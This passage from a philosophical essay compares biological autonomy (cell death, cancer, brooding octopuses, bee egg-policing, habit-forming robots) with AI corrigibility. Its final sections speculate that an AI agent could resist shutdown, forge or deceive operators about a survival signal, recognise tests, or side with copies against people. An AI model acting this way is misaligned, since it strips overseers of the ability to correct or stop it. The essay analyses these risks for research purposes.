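The first term is growth, which needs both food and existing material, and the second is decay. Apart from x = 0, the system is in balance when x² − Fx + 1 = 0, which gives

x = [F ± √(F² − 4)]/2

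At F = 2.5 the solutions are 2 and 0.5. A system that starts with x = 1 initially grows at a rate of 2.5 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.25 and settles at 2, the stable living state. One that starts with x = 0.4 shrinks, because it is below the threshold of 0.5. If F is less than 2, the quantity under the square root is negative, so no living state exists.

Suppose the system is at x = 2 and an overseer cuts F to 1.5. Decay now exceeds growth, and x falls to 0.5 after about 4.7 units of time. If the overseer restores F to 2.5 before then, the system recovers. After that, 2.5 is not enough, because a system below x = 1 recovers only if F rises above x + 1/x, which is 2.5 at x = 0.5 and 4.25 at x = 0.25. If the overseer instead cuts off the food completely, x reaches 0.5 after about 1.4 units, which leaves much less time to restore it.

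Suppose the system also collects pebbles, which have no effect on its food, and the overseer makes it collect shells instead. Neither pebbles nor shells appear in the equation, so x stays at 2.

| What the overseer does | Food supply F | What happens to x |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the food for good | Falls from 2.5 to 1.5 | Falls to 0 |
| Cuts the food for 3 units of time, then restores it | Falls to 1.5, then returns to 2.5 | Falls, then returns to 2 |
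| Makes the system collect shells instead of pebbles | Stays at 2.5 | Stays at 2 |
| Makes the system collect pebbles instead of food | Falls from 2.5 to 1.5 | Falls to 0 |

Under the viability norm, the first and last corrections are bad for the system, and the change from pebbles to shells is neither good nor bad. The temporary cut does no lasting harm, but a longer one would. A new goal is good or bad under this norm only because of its effect on F, as with the rat that learns to press a new lever.

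An enactivist might object that collecting pebbles could become a self-sustaining habit with its own norm. The change would then be bad by the habit's norm, but still not by the body's.

### What the system would have to detect

The material helps to make more of itself, so the system is self-producing in a minimal way. But nothing in the equation resists correction, even when the correction is fatal. When the overseer cuts the food, x declines. Resistance needs an additional mechanism, and different mechanisms would resist different corrections.

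Suppose the system has a sensor for F and searches for food whenever the level drops. If an overseer turns off a tap that supplies the food, the system will look elsewhere, and it may survive against the overseer's wishes. It is responding to the drop in F rather than to the overseer, just as a bacterium fleeing a toxin is responding to the toxin rather than to the technician who added it, though from outside this looks like resistance. The system might search just as hard during a brief interruption in the food supply that posed no danger.

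Now suppose the overseer leaves the food at 2.5 and adds a poison that doubles the rate of decay. The last term becomes −2x, so growth can no longer keep up with decay at any value of x, and the system dies without its sensor registering anything unusual.

A sensor for x would do better, because it would register both hunger and poison, which each reduce x. Barandiaran and Egbert recommend making behaviour depend on the cell's own metabolism in this way, and they cite experiments showing that many species of bacteria adjust their movements like this. They think such a link might be necessary for agency in the full sense. It would also make a drive to persist more general, since the system could respond to a danger without a separate sensor for it.

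But the sensor would respond only once x had begun to fall, so an off switch that worked instantly would leave the system no time to react. Before anyone pressed the switch, x and F would both be normal, just as an animal's body is normal while it walks towards a cliff. To resist, the system would have to know what the switch was for and predict that someone was going to press it. Omohundro's chess robot needs the same kind of foresight, and a system does not gain it by making its own parts.

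Adaptive creatures respond to what they sense, so they can also resist an intervention that is harmless or helpful by the viability norm, and cooperate with a fatal one. A cat fights the vet who is treating its infection because it reacts to being held down. A mouse walks into a trap because it smells cheese.

Which dangers an organism can detect depends largely on its ancestors. Heras-Escribano and colleagues argue that fully explaining why an organism is adapted requires its evolutionary history. Barandiaran agrees that evolution helps explain how organisms came to be so well organised, but denies that it is the source of their norms. Bacteria evolved defences against starvation and poison over a very long time, but their ancestors never faced off switches, so natural selection has not equipped them to resist one.

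Engineers who built a self-producing machine would choose its first sensors and responses. They could make it seek energy and repair damage without giving it any means of recognising a shutdown. But if the machine could also learn, it might learn to recognise an approaching shutdown, for example by noticing that a person walking towards the switch usually comes before a loss of power.

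## Whether survival is the goal that an organism's other goals serve

An organism with a drive to persist would resist correction only as far as that drive outweighed its other aims. Many accounts of autonomy treat survival as an organism's primary goal. Di Paolo wrote in 2003 that an organism actively seeks to continue existing, and that events are good or bad for it depending on whether they help it do so. On this view, an animal eats, hides and fights to stay alive.

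Some writers who share much of the enactive view reject the idea that an organism's other goals all serve survival. They argue that autonomy can't be the same as self-maintenance or closure, because animals sometimes act autonomously in ways that violate both. One of their examples is a mother octopus that gives up her life for her eggs. They think she follows a norm that belongs to brooding, and that her body's need to keep going doesn't explain this norm. They hold that an animal's norms arise from its activities in particular surroundings, so they don't expect a single norm to underlie them all.

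If they are right, the argument that self-maintenance brings resistance fails at the step that made continuation an organism's basic norm.

### An octopus and her eggs

In *Deep-Sea Octopus (Graneledone boreopacifica) Conducts the Longest-Known Egg-Brooding Period*, Robison, Seibel and Drazen (2014) describe a female that guarded one clutch of eggs for 53 months. In April 2007 their remotely operated vehicle found her crawling towards a rock, nearly 1,400 metres down in a submarine canyon off California. When it returned 38 days later, she was on the rock with her eggs. The researchers visited 18 times over the next four and a half years, recognised her by her scars, and kept finding her in the same place. By October 2011 she was gone, leaving about 160 torn and empty egg cases.

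She seems to have eaten little or nothing. Crabs and shrimps often came close, but the researchers only saw her push them away, and she ignored the pieces of crab they offered her with the vehicle's arm. Over the years she shrank, her eyes clouded and her skin went slack. The researchers were present for only a small fraction of the time, so she may have fed unseen. They didn't see her die, but they write that brooding females invariably do.

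She still maintained herself, because she had to stay alive until the eggs hatched. Without her, they could have suffocated or been eaten. Robison and colleagues point out that brooding gave her a much longer adult life than most estimates allow for octopuses and their relatives. Her survival was a means of protecting the eggs, much as the chess robot's continued running is a means of playing chess.

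Her indifference to the crab doesn't show that she weighed a meal against her young, either. According to *Cephalopods as Predators*, brooding female common octopuses eat about 90% less than usual. The drive to feed, on which survival depends, may weaken at this stage of life, leaving no appetite to overcome and no conflict between two goals.

### Males that die after one mating season

Male antechinuses, small insect-eating marsupials from Australia, die after a single mating season, before they are a year old. In *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals* (semelparity means breeding only once), Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez (2026) explain that rising testosterone at maturity sets off a runaway stress response, which fuels a brief period of searching and mating without food or sleep. A single mating can last 12 to 14 hours. The same stress response wrecks the immune system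 and breaks down muscle. Males that fail to mate die too, so exhaustion isn't the cause. Only castrated males can survive.

Fisher, Dickman and colleagues (2013), in *Sperm competition drives the evolution of suicidal reproduction in mammals*, trace males' death after mating to competition between them. Where insect numbers peak at a predictable time of year, females benefit from timing their young to match, which shortens the mating season. Females also mate with several males during that short season, so a male that puts all his energy into mating may father more young than one that conserves some. Among marsupials whose males seldom survive mating, the species in which all males die have shorter mating seasons and larger testes for their body size.

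The male antechinus is a weaker example than the octopus of a goal that outranks survival, because his own hormones kill him whatever he does. But he is harder to explain with the theory of autonomy, because processes inside him break down the body that, under the theory, they would be expected to maintain.

Male redback spiders come closer to seeking death. During mating, the male flips himself into the female's mouth. If she eats him, sperm transfer lasts longer and she is less likely to mate with a rival, so he fathers more young. While she eats, he draws his vital organs into a protected part of his body, but this self-protection lasts only a few minutes and serves reproduction, by keeping him alive long enough to transfer more sperm.

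Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez count only about 5,000 species that breed just once among a million named animal species, or 0.5%. They treat breeding once as one end of a continuum, however, because animals that breed repeatedly also give up some of their chances of survival to produce young. The octopus and the spider are extreme cases of a trade-off that many animals make.

### Whether the norm belongs to the lineage

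A defender of self-maintenance can reply that the octopus's death keeps her lineage going. Ruiz-Mirazo, Peretó and Moreno proposed a definition of life in 2004 that gives this reply some support. According to *Life as Plasmas* (2026), the definition requires a living system to have basic autonomy, which means that it regenerates its own processes and maintains an active boundary. The system must also belong to a collective with a history, in which organisms pass on records that allow complexity to keep increasing.

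The claim that an organism's basic norm is to continue its lineage goes further than this definition, and it means individual survival is no longer the basic norm. The reply also needs a definition of lineage. If a lineage is the whole population, the antechinus is a poor example, because Fisher and colleagues reject the old suggestion that males die to leave more food for their relatives. If it is an individual's own descendants, the antechinus and the octopus both fit, but mules do not, because nearly all of them are sterile. Yet starving is as bad for a mule as for a horse. It would also be bad for a system that has basic autonomy but takes no part in evolution, which the 2004 definition allows for. So at least some norms must come from the individual.

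A machine whose basic norm was to continue its lineage might be easy to shut down but hard to prevent from copying itself. Once it had enough descendants, it could accept its own shutdown, as Bostrom's program could if a copy took over its goal. An order to stop making copies, however, would threaten its lineage.

### Whether past selection supplies the norm

Other defenders of biological norms derive them from evolutionary history. On the selected-effect account, a trait's function is the effect that led natural selection to favour it. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals' ancestors to reproduce, so a heart that thumps without pumping has malfunctioned. Barandiaran and Rama note that most work in teleosemantics, which explains meaning in terms of biological norms, relies on this account. On the selected-effect account, the brooding octopus is behaving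 as she should.

Selection can favour parents that die, and a simple count shows why. Suppose each newborn has a probability C of surviving to breed the next year. A parent that spends everything on one season produces B₁ young and dies. A parent that holds something back produces B₂ young and has a probability P of surviving to breed again. The next year, the number of breeding animals each leaves is, on average:

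Breeds once: C × B₁

Breeds again: C × B₂ + P

Breeding once does better when C(B₁ − B₂) > P. If C is 0.1 and P is 0.5, the parent that dies needs more than five extra young to come out ahead. If P is only 0.1, because breeding adults are unlikely to survive another year anyway, it needs more than one. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez find that this kind of explanation fits female salmon, which make a long and dangerous journey upriver to spawn. It doesn't fit male antechinuses, because females share the males' home ranges and nests and can live for two years. The males' success rises steeply with mating effort.

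In this count, the parent's survival is worth exactly as much as one more offspring that lives to breed.

Writers who separate autonomy from self-maintenance answer that if the octopus broods because her genes make her, then evolution, rather than the closure of her own processes, has supplied the value of brooding. They also doubt that genes determine complex behaviour so directly.

Like the appeal to lineage, the selected-effect account therefore gives up individual survival as the basic norm. It also gives up the claim that an organism's norms come from its present organisation. If an exact copy of a bacterium formed by chance, it would have no history of selection and so no selected functions, although it would fall apart without sugar like any other bacterium.

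The account implies, though its defenders do not draw this conclusion, that a machine's norms would depend on the process that selected it. If developers kept the versions that accepted correction and discarded the rest, as breeders do with docile dogs, accepting correction could become one of the machine's functions. A version that resisted correction would then be malfunctioning. Selection for something else, such as finishing tasks by any means, could instead make resisting correction a function.

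### Habits that keep themselves going

Theorists of autonomy can avoid both concessions by keeping the norm inside the organism and changing their account of what it maintains. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) write that organisms are concerned with how they live as well as with staying alive. They use the term sensorimotor autonomy for stable, self-sustaining patterns of sensing and moving that give an agent values, norms and goals. They credit the strategy of building robots with such patterns to Di Paolo, who later developed the theory with Buhrmann and Barandiaran in *Sensorimotor Life* (2017). The strategy is attractive in practice because robots can acquire habits, whereas engineers have found it hard to build a robot that produces itself.

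On this theory, a habit is a pattern of behaviour that lasts because the agent keeps enacting it. Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, compare it to a trail across grass. The more people walk on the trail, the less grass grows there, and the more likely the next person is to take it. If people stop using it, the grass grows back. *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* quotes a similar description, in which a habit "calls" for its exercise and the exercise makes it more durable.

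A habit is already a tendency to do what keeps it in existence. The step from a norm to a drive is therefore much smaller for a habit than for Barandiaran and Egbert's model cell, whose norm had no effect on how the cell behaved.

### A robot that returns to its habits

Egbert and Barandiaran tested the idea with a simulated robot whose controller records what it does. Each record, called a node, stores the robot's sensor readings and motor settings and how they were changing at the time. When the robot returns to a similar state, the nearby nodes push its motors to change as they did before. The nodes also draw the robot towards states it has already been in.

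Every node has a weight w, which starts at 0. If D is the distance between the node's state and the robot's present state, on a scale where each sensor and motor ranges from 0 to 1, the weight changes as follows:

dw/dt = −1 + 20/(1 + e^(1000D²))

When the robot is exactly in the node's state, D is 0 and the weight rises by 9 per unit of time. When the robot is far away, the weight falls by 1 per unit. The two effects balance at a distance of about 0.054. The weight determines how strongly the node affects the motors:

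influence = 2/(1 + e^(−0.0025w))

A new node has an influence of 1, which falls to about 0.15 if the robot stays away from the node for 1,000 units of time. A pattern of behaviour lasts only if it keeps bringing the robot back to the states that make it up.

In the simplest experiment, the robot could move along a line with a light on it. The experimenters drove it back and forth on one side of the light for 20 units of time, then let the controller take over. The robot kept moving in nearly the same way. When the experimenters later put it back at its starting point, it soon returned to the same movement at the same distance from the light.

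They then gave a robot with two wheels and two light sensors 100 units of training, in some cases to approach a light and in others to avoid it. Every 50 units they moved the robot to a random place. The trained behaviour lasted longer than its nodes could have survived without reinforcement, so the robot's own activity must have been renewing them. In another experiment the robot received random nodes but no training, and habits still formed.

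The robot has no metabolism, so it gains nothing from the light. It could keep up a habit of either seeking the light or avoiding it. A habit can therefore sustain itself without helping to sustain the body that carries it out, as smoking does.

The model doesn't support the whole theory, though. The robot's body would stay just as sound even if every habit faded, so only the habits are precarious. The controller also can't maintain every pattern. For example, it couldn't learn to oscillate at one amplitude for ten seconds and then switch to another, because nothing the robot senses indicates when to switch.

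### Correcting a system that maintains its habits

Egbert and Barandiaran don't discuss correction by overseers, but their equations suggest how such a robot would respond. Pausing the whole simulation would do no harm, because the weights would stop falling too. But locking the robot's motors while the weights kept changing would strengthen the nodes closest to the state in which it was stuck, and the robot would gradually lose the rest of the habit.

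When somebody moves the robot, it soon returns to its habit, but like the bacterium fleeing a toxin, it isn't responding to the person.

Giving the robot a new habit takes longer. Suppose a node has reached a weight of 1,000, which gives it an influence of about 1.85. If an overseer then drives the robot through a different pattern for 100 units, the weight falls to about 900 and the influence to 1.81. The robot doesn't oppose the training, but the old habit is still almost as strong as before and may take over again if the robot returns to the old situation.

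An agent with foresight that maintained a way of behaving could accept a pause if it expected to carry on afterwards. It might also accept permanent shutdown once an activity was complete, much as a mother octopus stays alive until her eggs hatch and then dies. Permanent shutdown before the activity was complete would end it as well as the agent. A change to the agent's habits or goals would threaten its way of behaving even if its body kept running for years. It might choose to be shut down instead, as some people have accepted execution rather than renounce their religion.

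This reverses the order of threats that follows from metabolism and is closer to the chess robot's position. But the chess robot defends its goal because of what it expects to achieve, whereas a habit persists through repetition, whether or not it achieves anything.

### Relearning and deeper changes

Organisms constantly change their habits, and they would learn very little if they defended every one. Kiverstein and colleagues discuss critics who think that open-ended change, such as metamorphosis or learning new skills, is essential to organisms. They suggest that agents may be metastable, meaning that they move among patterns of activity without settling permanently into any of them. People also become bored with their own habits, or disgusted by them, which would be strange if the only standard for a habit were whether it continued.

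An enactivist can answer that an agent maintains a network of habits rather than each habit separately. Someone who learns to drive on the other side of the road changes one deep habit and keeps thousands of others. On this account, only a large change would threaten the agent, as with the neural identity that Weber and Varela describe, but the theory doesn't specify how large. Kiefer's view that living things can revise their own controls at any level would leave an agent even less to defend.

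The biologist Jerome Wodinsky removed the optic glands, which produce hormones, from brooding octopuses of another species. *Cephalopods as Predators* reports that the females stopped brooding, began to feed again and lived longer than normal. *Reproductive Suicide* reports that castration before spawning raised the maximum lifespan of sockeye salmon, which normally die after spawning, from 4.8 to 8.5 years.

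These results count against the idea that changing an organism's deepest goals necessarily destroys the organism. Brooding had taken over the octopus's life, and an operation that ended the brooding left her healthier. The operation was good for her by the norm of self-maintenance but disastrous by the norm of brooding, because she abandoned her eggs.

The octopus could not have known what the operation would do, so her case doesn't show whether an agent that understood such a change would accept it. An agent that cared about its eggs as she did and could foresee the result would have a reason to resist the surgeon, even though the surgery would prolong its life.

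## Whether an autonomous system can answer to a larger whole

Some living things maintain themselves while under the control of a larger whole. A cell in an animal's body builds its own parts, but the body controls when the cell divides, where it stays and often when it dies. If such a cell is autonomous, then autonomy is compatible with at least some correction. Whether the cell is autonomous depends partly on whether autonomy means independence.

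### Autonomy and independence

Theorists of biological autonomy think that an autonomous system depends on its environment. According to an early definition quoted in *Defining the Environment in Organism–Environment Systems*, a cell remains a unit only while it keeps up its organisation "under permanent turnover of matter". That matter must come from outside, so a sealed cell would soon die. *Biological Autonomy* describes closure and the organism's continual coupling with its environment as central to the approach that Maturana and Varela began. Moreno and Mossio's theory also includes this dependence. As *Integrating Multicellular Systems* (Bich, 2023) explains, the components of a living system exchange matter and energy with their surroundings.

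An organism is distinctive because it regulates this dependence. The gut bacterium *E. coli* needs sugar, but it makes the enzymes for digesting lactose only when lactose is present and glucose, which it uses first, is scarce. Its own molecules determine which sugar it uses.

*Regulation in ecological systems* lists five conditions that Bich and colleagues set for regulation of this kind. The system must make its own regulating part. That part must operate on a different timescale from the processes it regulates, and a specific change inside or outside the system must trigger it. The regulating part must then switch the system to a different way of running its metabolism, and the new way must be able to cope with the change.

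An overseer fails the first condition because the system did not make the overseer. Being redirected by an overseer is therefore not self-regulation, even if the system depends on the overseer for all its power. A system can get everything it needs from others and still be autonomous. It is harder to say whether it is still autonomous when others also control how it uses what they provide.

### Cells that a body controls

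Bich describes an animal's cells as autonomous agents, and follows Soto and Sonnenschein in holding that cells divide and move unless something prevents them. A body therefore has to control them. Control, in Bich's sense, requires a part that responds to conditions by changing what other parts do. A water pipe constrains the water inside it but doesn't control it, because the pipe can't adjust to conditions.

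Much of the control comes from the extracellular matrix, a mesh of proteins and carbohydrates around the cells. In the developing mammary gland, cells in a fibrous matrix pull on the fibres, move along them and form ducts. Cells in a globular matrix have nothing to pull on, so they multiply in place and form a hollow ball. Hormones act over longer distances. When blood sugar rises, the pancreas releases insulin, which makes muscle and fat cells take in more glucose. Bich points out that such control can change what a part does because of conditions the part cannot detect. Similarly, an overseer could change what an agent does because of something the agent doesn't know.

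These are cases of redirection. Differentiation comes closest to a change of goals. Signals from neighbouring cells and the extracellular matrix lead an embryonic cell to become, say, a nerve cell rather than a skin cell. The cell then behaves differently for the rest of its life, but it keeps making its own components.

Bacteria can also live under collective control. Many settle on surfaces and produce a slimy matrix, forming a biofilm. The matrix jams their flagella, which triggers signals that make them produce more matrix, jamming the flagella of others. But when food runs short in the inner layers or waste builds up, the matrix dissolves and the bacteria disperse. Most animal cells can't leave the body in this way. Bich concludes that individuality comes in degrees, and that a biofilm is a weaker individual than an animal because it has no long-range control like that of hormones and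 nerves.

If an animal and its cells are both autonomous, autonomy exists at more than one level. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, treat this as a general principle of life. One of their examples is the newt's kidney tubule, which normally has eight to ten cells around its central channel. In newts with extra copies of their genome, the cells are larger and fewer of them form each tubule. When the cells are enormous, a single cell bends around itself to form the same kind of channel. Pezzulo and Levin interpret this as a group of cells pursuing a goal too large for any one of them. A goal in this sense need only be a state that the system tends to restore. They add that an organism must keep working to align its parts with such goals, because the parts are active and change over time.

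Moreno and Mossio's account of biological functions also allows for autonomy at two levels. *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups* describes the account's conditions: a part has a function if it helps to maintain the organisation of a whole, that organisation helps to maintain the part, and the whole has closure. A liver cell meets these conditions. None of them requires the part to lose its own closure, so a cell could be autonomous and still have a function in a body.

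### How a cell kills itself

A body's most drastic correction is to have a cell kill itself, which is called programmed cell death or apoptosis. Alberts, Johnson and Lewis (2002) report in *Programmed Cell Death (Apoptosis)* that billions of cells die every hour in a healthy adult's bone marrow and intestine, and that most of these cells are healthy. In mouse embryos, the paws start out paddle-shaped, and the digits separate when the cells between them die.

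The process has several steps:

1. A signal starts it. From outside, an immune cell called a killer lymphocyte may bind to a "death receptor" on the cell's surface. From inside, damage or stress may cause the cell's mitochondria, which supply most of its energy, to release a protein called cytochrome c.
2. Either signal causes adaptor proteins to gather up procaspases, the inactive forms of protein-cutting enzymes called caspases. Crowded together, the procaspases become active, in some cases by cutting one another.
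3. The first active caspases activate many more. Beyond a certain point, the cell can't reverse the process.
4. Caspases break down the lining of the nucleus and release an enzyme that cuts up the DNA. The cell shrinks.
5. The cell's surface changes, and a neighbouring or scavenging cell engulfs it before its contents leak out.

A cell that dies of an injury, by contrast, usually bursts and inflames the tissue around it.

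Alberts and colleagues say that every animal cell with a nucleus contains procaspases. The cell makes them in advance, along with the proteins that hold them in check. It therefore produces and maintains its own off switch, which the bacterium in earlier examples lacked. A dying animal cell carries out most of its own destruction rather than merely failing to resist it.

Apoptosis, or programmed cell death, is awkward for the claim that self-production brings a drive to persist. Maturana and Varela held that a self-producing system subordinates all changes to maintaining its own organisation, but apoptosis subordinates the cell's organisation to the body's. A defender could reply that only the whole animal is autonomous. But an animal cell can live and divide in a dish, making its own membrane and enzymes, so the defender would need a reason to count a bacterium as autonomous but not this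 cell. One possible reason is that the animal cell needs signals from other cells to stay alive.

### Death unless other cells prevent it

Sympathetic nerve cells help control the internal organs, and embryos make about twice as many as will survive. The tissues these cells connect to release limited amounts of a protein called nerve growth factor, and the cells compete for it. Those that don't get enough kill themselves. In 1992 the biologist Martin Raff proposed that most animal cells are likewise programmed to kill themselves unless other cells keep signalling them not to.

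Raff's group first tested the idea on oligodendrocytes, the cells that wrap nerve fibres in insulation. According to *Cell death in the oligodendrocyte lineage*, about half of the new ones in a young rat's optic nerve die. They die quickly when alone in a dish, but a growth factor called PDGF can keep them alive. Raising PDGF levels in the developing nerve prevented up to 90% of the deaths and doubled the number of oligodendrocytes.

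In *Cell number control and timing in animal development*, Raff, Durand and Gao (1998) suggest that each new oligodendrocyte needs a signal from a nerve fibre to survive, and that about half fail to find one. Three experiments support this. When researchers cut the optic nerve so that its fibres degenerated, the oligodendrocytes died. When they increased the number of fibres, fewer oligodendrocytes died. When they caused mouse embryos to produce too many oligodendrocytes in the spinal cord, extra deaths brought the number back to normal. The signal had not yet been identified.

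Ishizaki, Voyvodic and colleagues (1993), in *Control of lens epithelial cell survival*, looked for an exception in the lens of the eye, which contains only one type of cell and, when mature, has no blood vessels or nerves. Its cells therefore seemed likely to survive without signals from others. Sheets of rat lens cells survived for more than a month with no other cell types and no added protein, but the cells died by apoptosis when the researchers separated them and spread them thinly. Fluid from crowded cultures kept sparse ones alive, which suggests that lens cells release substances that help one another survive. Ishizaki, Burne and Raff (1994), in *Autocrine signals enable chondrocytes to survive in culture*, found the same pattern in cartilage cells, and fluid from cultures of either cell type could sustain the other.

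The signal need not come directly from a cell. Meredith, Fazeli and Schwartz (1993), in *The extracellular matrix as a cell survival factor*, found that human endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, quickly kill themselves when they lose contact with the matrix. A cell that leaves its proper place is therefore likely to die.

The evidence for Raff's proposal is good for the cell types that researchers have tested, but mammals have hundreds of types, and the cells of very early embryos are a known exception. This kind of control also has a limit, because the lens and cartilage experiments showed that cells of a single type can keep one another alive without any signal from the rest of the body. Engineers could similarly build agents that run only while they receive a signal, but people would control those agents only as long as the agents couldn't send the signal to one another.

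Survival signals may also control feeding. The cancer biologist Craig Thompson (2014), in *What cancer is teaching us about cellular metabolism*, says that without growth factors, mammalian cells cannot take up enough nutrients to meet their energy needs, even when nutrients are plentiful. *Growth factor regulation of autophagy and cell survival* (Lum, Bauer and colleagues, 2005) reports that mouse cells lacking Bax and Bak, two proteins needed for most apoptosis, wasted away and eventually died without growth factor. In later experiments, similar cells shrank and stopped dividing but lived for more than two weeks on small amounts of glucose, and they grew and divided again when the growth factor returned.

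If Thompson is right, a mammalian cell, unlike *E. coli*, doesn't fully regulate its own intake, so it is less autonomous than the bacterium. The later experiments suggest that mammalian cells keep some ability to feed themselves. They also show that a self-maintaining system can stop growing and dividing for weeks and survive with its organisation intact.

### Cancer as escape from control

In *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer*, Maley, Boddy and colleagues (2025) describe six kinds of cooperation that complex bodies depend on. Cells limit their division, die when the body needs them to, share resources, specialise, maintain the material around them and stay together. In cancer, all six can break down. A cell that divides when it shouldn't, or takes more than its share of food, leaves more descendants inside the body than its neighbours. Natural selection among cells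 then favours it, even though its success may kill the animal.

Cheating by cells seems to occur wherever there are complex bodies. In *Cancer across the tree of life*, Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015) found disorganised masses of unspecialised cells in every form of multicellular life they reviewed. Maley and colleagues add that cheating is harder to deal with when cells stay together, because cooperating cells can't leave the cheaters behind. The body has to find and remove them, partly through the immune system. Cancer cells may also begin to cooperate with one another. Clusters that break away together are more likely to start new tumours than single cells are.

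A cancer cell escapes correction and gains some control over its own life, but it does not become independent. Thompson reports that mutations in the genes for growth signals can make a cell take in more glucose than it needs, whatever the body requires. The cell still gets its food and oxygen from the blood, and it usually dies with the animal. On Moreno and Mossio's account, it has also lost its function, because it no longer helps to maintain the body that maintains it.

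Mutations arise by chance, and cells that happen to ignore signals to stop become more common, without any cell needing to want to live. So even if every healthy cell responds to correction, copying errors can produce cells that don't. The disposition to respond to correction has to survive copying as well as exist in the original, which is close to what Soares and colleagues require of an agent that builds other agents.

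Soto and Sonnenschein argue that cancer starts when the organisation of a tissue breaks down and no longer restrains cells that would divide by default, rather than with a rogue cell. If they are right, the controls fail first, and the cells need no new disposition to escape them. An overseer would then have to attend as much to maintaining the means of correction as to the agent's goals.

### Mitochondria

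Mitochondria descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell more than a billion years ago. They still have their own DNA and ribosomes, and their ribosomes are similar enough to bacterial ones that some antibiotics interfere with both.

Free-living bacteria usually have thousands of genes. Human mitochondria have 37, and only 13 of those code for proteins, although a mitochondrion uses more than a thousand kinds of protein. Many of their bacterial ancestors' genes disappeared, and others moved to the cell's nucleus. The cell now makes nearly all of a mitochondrion's proteins and sends them in through its membranes. The mitochondrion can't build its own parts without the cell, so it has lost most of the autonomy its ancestors had.

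The cell also controls when mitochondria divide, and destroys many of the faulty ones. One method depends on the protein PINK1. A healthy mitochondrion draws PINK1 in through its membranes, and the cell breaks it down. A damaged one loses the voltage that pulls the protein in, so PINK1 collects on the outside and attracts a second protein, Parkin, which helps mark the mitochondrion for digestion. Genes in the nucleus encode both proteins. A mitochondrion has almost no means of resisting, so its removal is weak evidence about whether an autonomous system could accept correction.

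The correction serves the cell, and usually mitochondria as a group, because they survive only if the cell does. But the interests of mitochondria and their host can diverge. Most plants pass on their mitochondria through seeds, not pollen. In many species, some mitochondria carry genes that stop the plant from making working pollen. If the plant then makes more seeds, these mitochondria spread. Plants have evolved genes in the nucleus that restore the pollen. So mitochondria, which descend from bacteria and have lost most of their genes, can still retain a few that work against their host.

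### Honeybee workers

A worker honeybee is an organism with her own metabolism, senses and behaviour. She doesn't mate, but she can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. In a colony with a queen, other workers usually eat these eggs. Biologists call this worker policing.

In 1989 Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher placed male eggs in honeybee colonies, some laid by queens and some by workers. The bees removed nearly all the workers' eggs within a day but left far more of the queens'. Although workers lay some of the male eggs in an ordinary colony, only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son.

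Relatedness helps to explain why. It measures the chance that a gene taken at random from one bee has a copy in another because they inherited it from the same ancestor. A worker's relatedness to her own son is 1/2, and to the queen's son, her brother, it is 1/4. Her relatedness to another worker's son depends on how many males the queen mated with. If *n* males fathered equal shares of the workers, it is on average

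1/8 + 1/(4*n*)

If the queen mates with one male, a worker's relatedness to her sisters' sons is 3/8, which is higher than her relatedness to her brothers (1/4). If the queen mates with two males, the two values are equal. Honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more males, and with ten, a worker's relatedness to her sisters' sons is only 0.15. Other things being equal, each worker can therefore pass on more of her genes by laying eggs herself and destroying those of other workers.

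This correction serves the other workers and the queen at the expense of the worker who laid the egg. The bees thwart her attempt to reproduce but leave her alive and don't stop her other activities. Tom Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared ten species of bees and wasps in 2006 and found that fewer workers laid eggs where policing was more effective. If a honeybee colony loses its queen and can't replace her, policing breaks down and many workers start to lay. Their restraint seems to depend at least partly on other bees removing their eggs, whereas a healthy cell carries the means of its own death.

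Policing can also fail. Some workers of the Cape honeybee, a South African subspecies, lay unfertilised eggs that develop into females. Since about 1990, one lineage of these workers has spread through the hives of a neighbouring subspecies. The host bees fail to remove enough of the eggs, and the newcomers do little work, so the colony eventually dies. Like a cancer, the lineage multiplies by using up the colony that supports it, but these bees can move to another colony.

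### Comparing a cell with a corrigible agent

A healthy animal cell comes close to meeting the four requirements that Soares and colleagues set for corrigibility. It assists in its own shutdown and keeps the machinery for doing so in working order. A damaged cell may even trigger this machinery without an outside signal. When the cell divides, its daughters inherit the machinery. The remaining requirement is that an agent must not manipulate or deceive its overseers, and a healthy cell doesn't do so because it can't plan to.

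That last difference is large. Death by default works on a cell because the cell can't work out why the survival signals come or how to get them without doing its job. Omohundro's chess robot could work this out, and if it ran only while its operators kept sending a signal, it would have a reason to copy the signal or deceive the operators into sending it. Even without foresight, a lineage of cells can lose its dependence on such signals through mutation and selection, as happens in cancer.

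The arrangement in bodies also rests on shared genes. Apart from new mutations, a skin or liver cell has the same genes as the egg or sperm cells that may pass them on. It would normally leave no descendants outside the body even if it survived, so dying for the body's benefit doesn't make its genes less likely to be passed on. The cell doesn't need to care about the body for this to work, unlike in the proposal that shared vulnerability could lead an agent to care for people.

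An artificial agent shares no genes with its overseers. The nearest equivalent is probably shared goals, and an agent may share those more fully with its copies than with people. Bostrom's program, which would allow its own deletion if a copy carried on, relates to its copies as a body cell relates to the other cells in the body. It has no such relation to an overseer who wants to delete them all. If the comparison holds, agents with the same goals might sacrifice themselves for one another and still resist people.

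Natural selection has also had hundreds of millions of years to improve the control of cells in animal bodies. Animals whose cells escaped control early in life left fewer young, so the survivors' descendants inherited several safeguards. An oligodendrocyte in a dish, for example, needs at least three different survival factors to live for long. Developers can test and discard systems much faster than evolution does, but they can select only against the failures they detect. They also have to control agents that, unlike cells, may recognise when they are being tested.

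Honeybees may be a closer comparison, because workers are separate agents with partly conflicting interests. They police each other by eating eggs that other workers lay. But this works among bees of similar ability, who greatly outnumber any one offender, and people overseeing a more capable AI agent might have neither advantage. They could use other AI systems as police, but those systems would need a reason to side with people and might break the rules they enforce, just as a worker that eats her sister's egg may still lay one of her own.

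A larger whole may not serve the interests of its parts. An animal's body kills healthy cells when this helps the animal, and nobody thinks this wrongs the cells. If people and artificial agents formed a self-maintaining whole of that kind, people would be among its parts. Corrigibility is meant to keep overseers in control, but no cell controls the body, and almost any cell can be replaced.

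## What artificial agents do when they must keep themselves going

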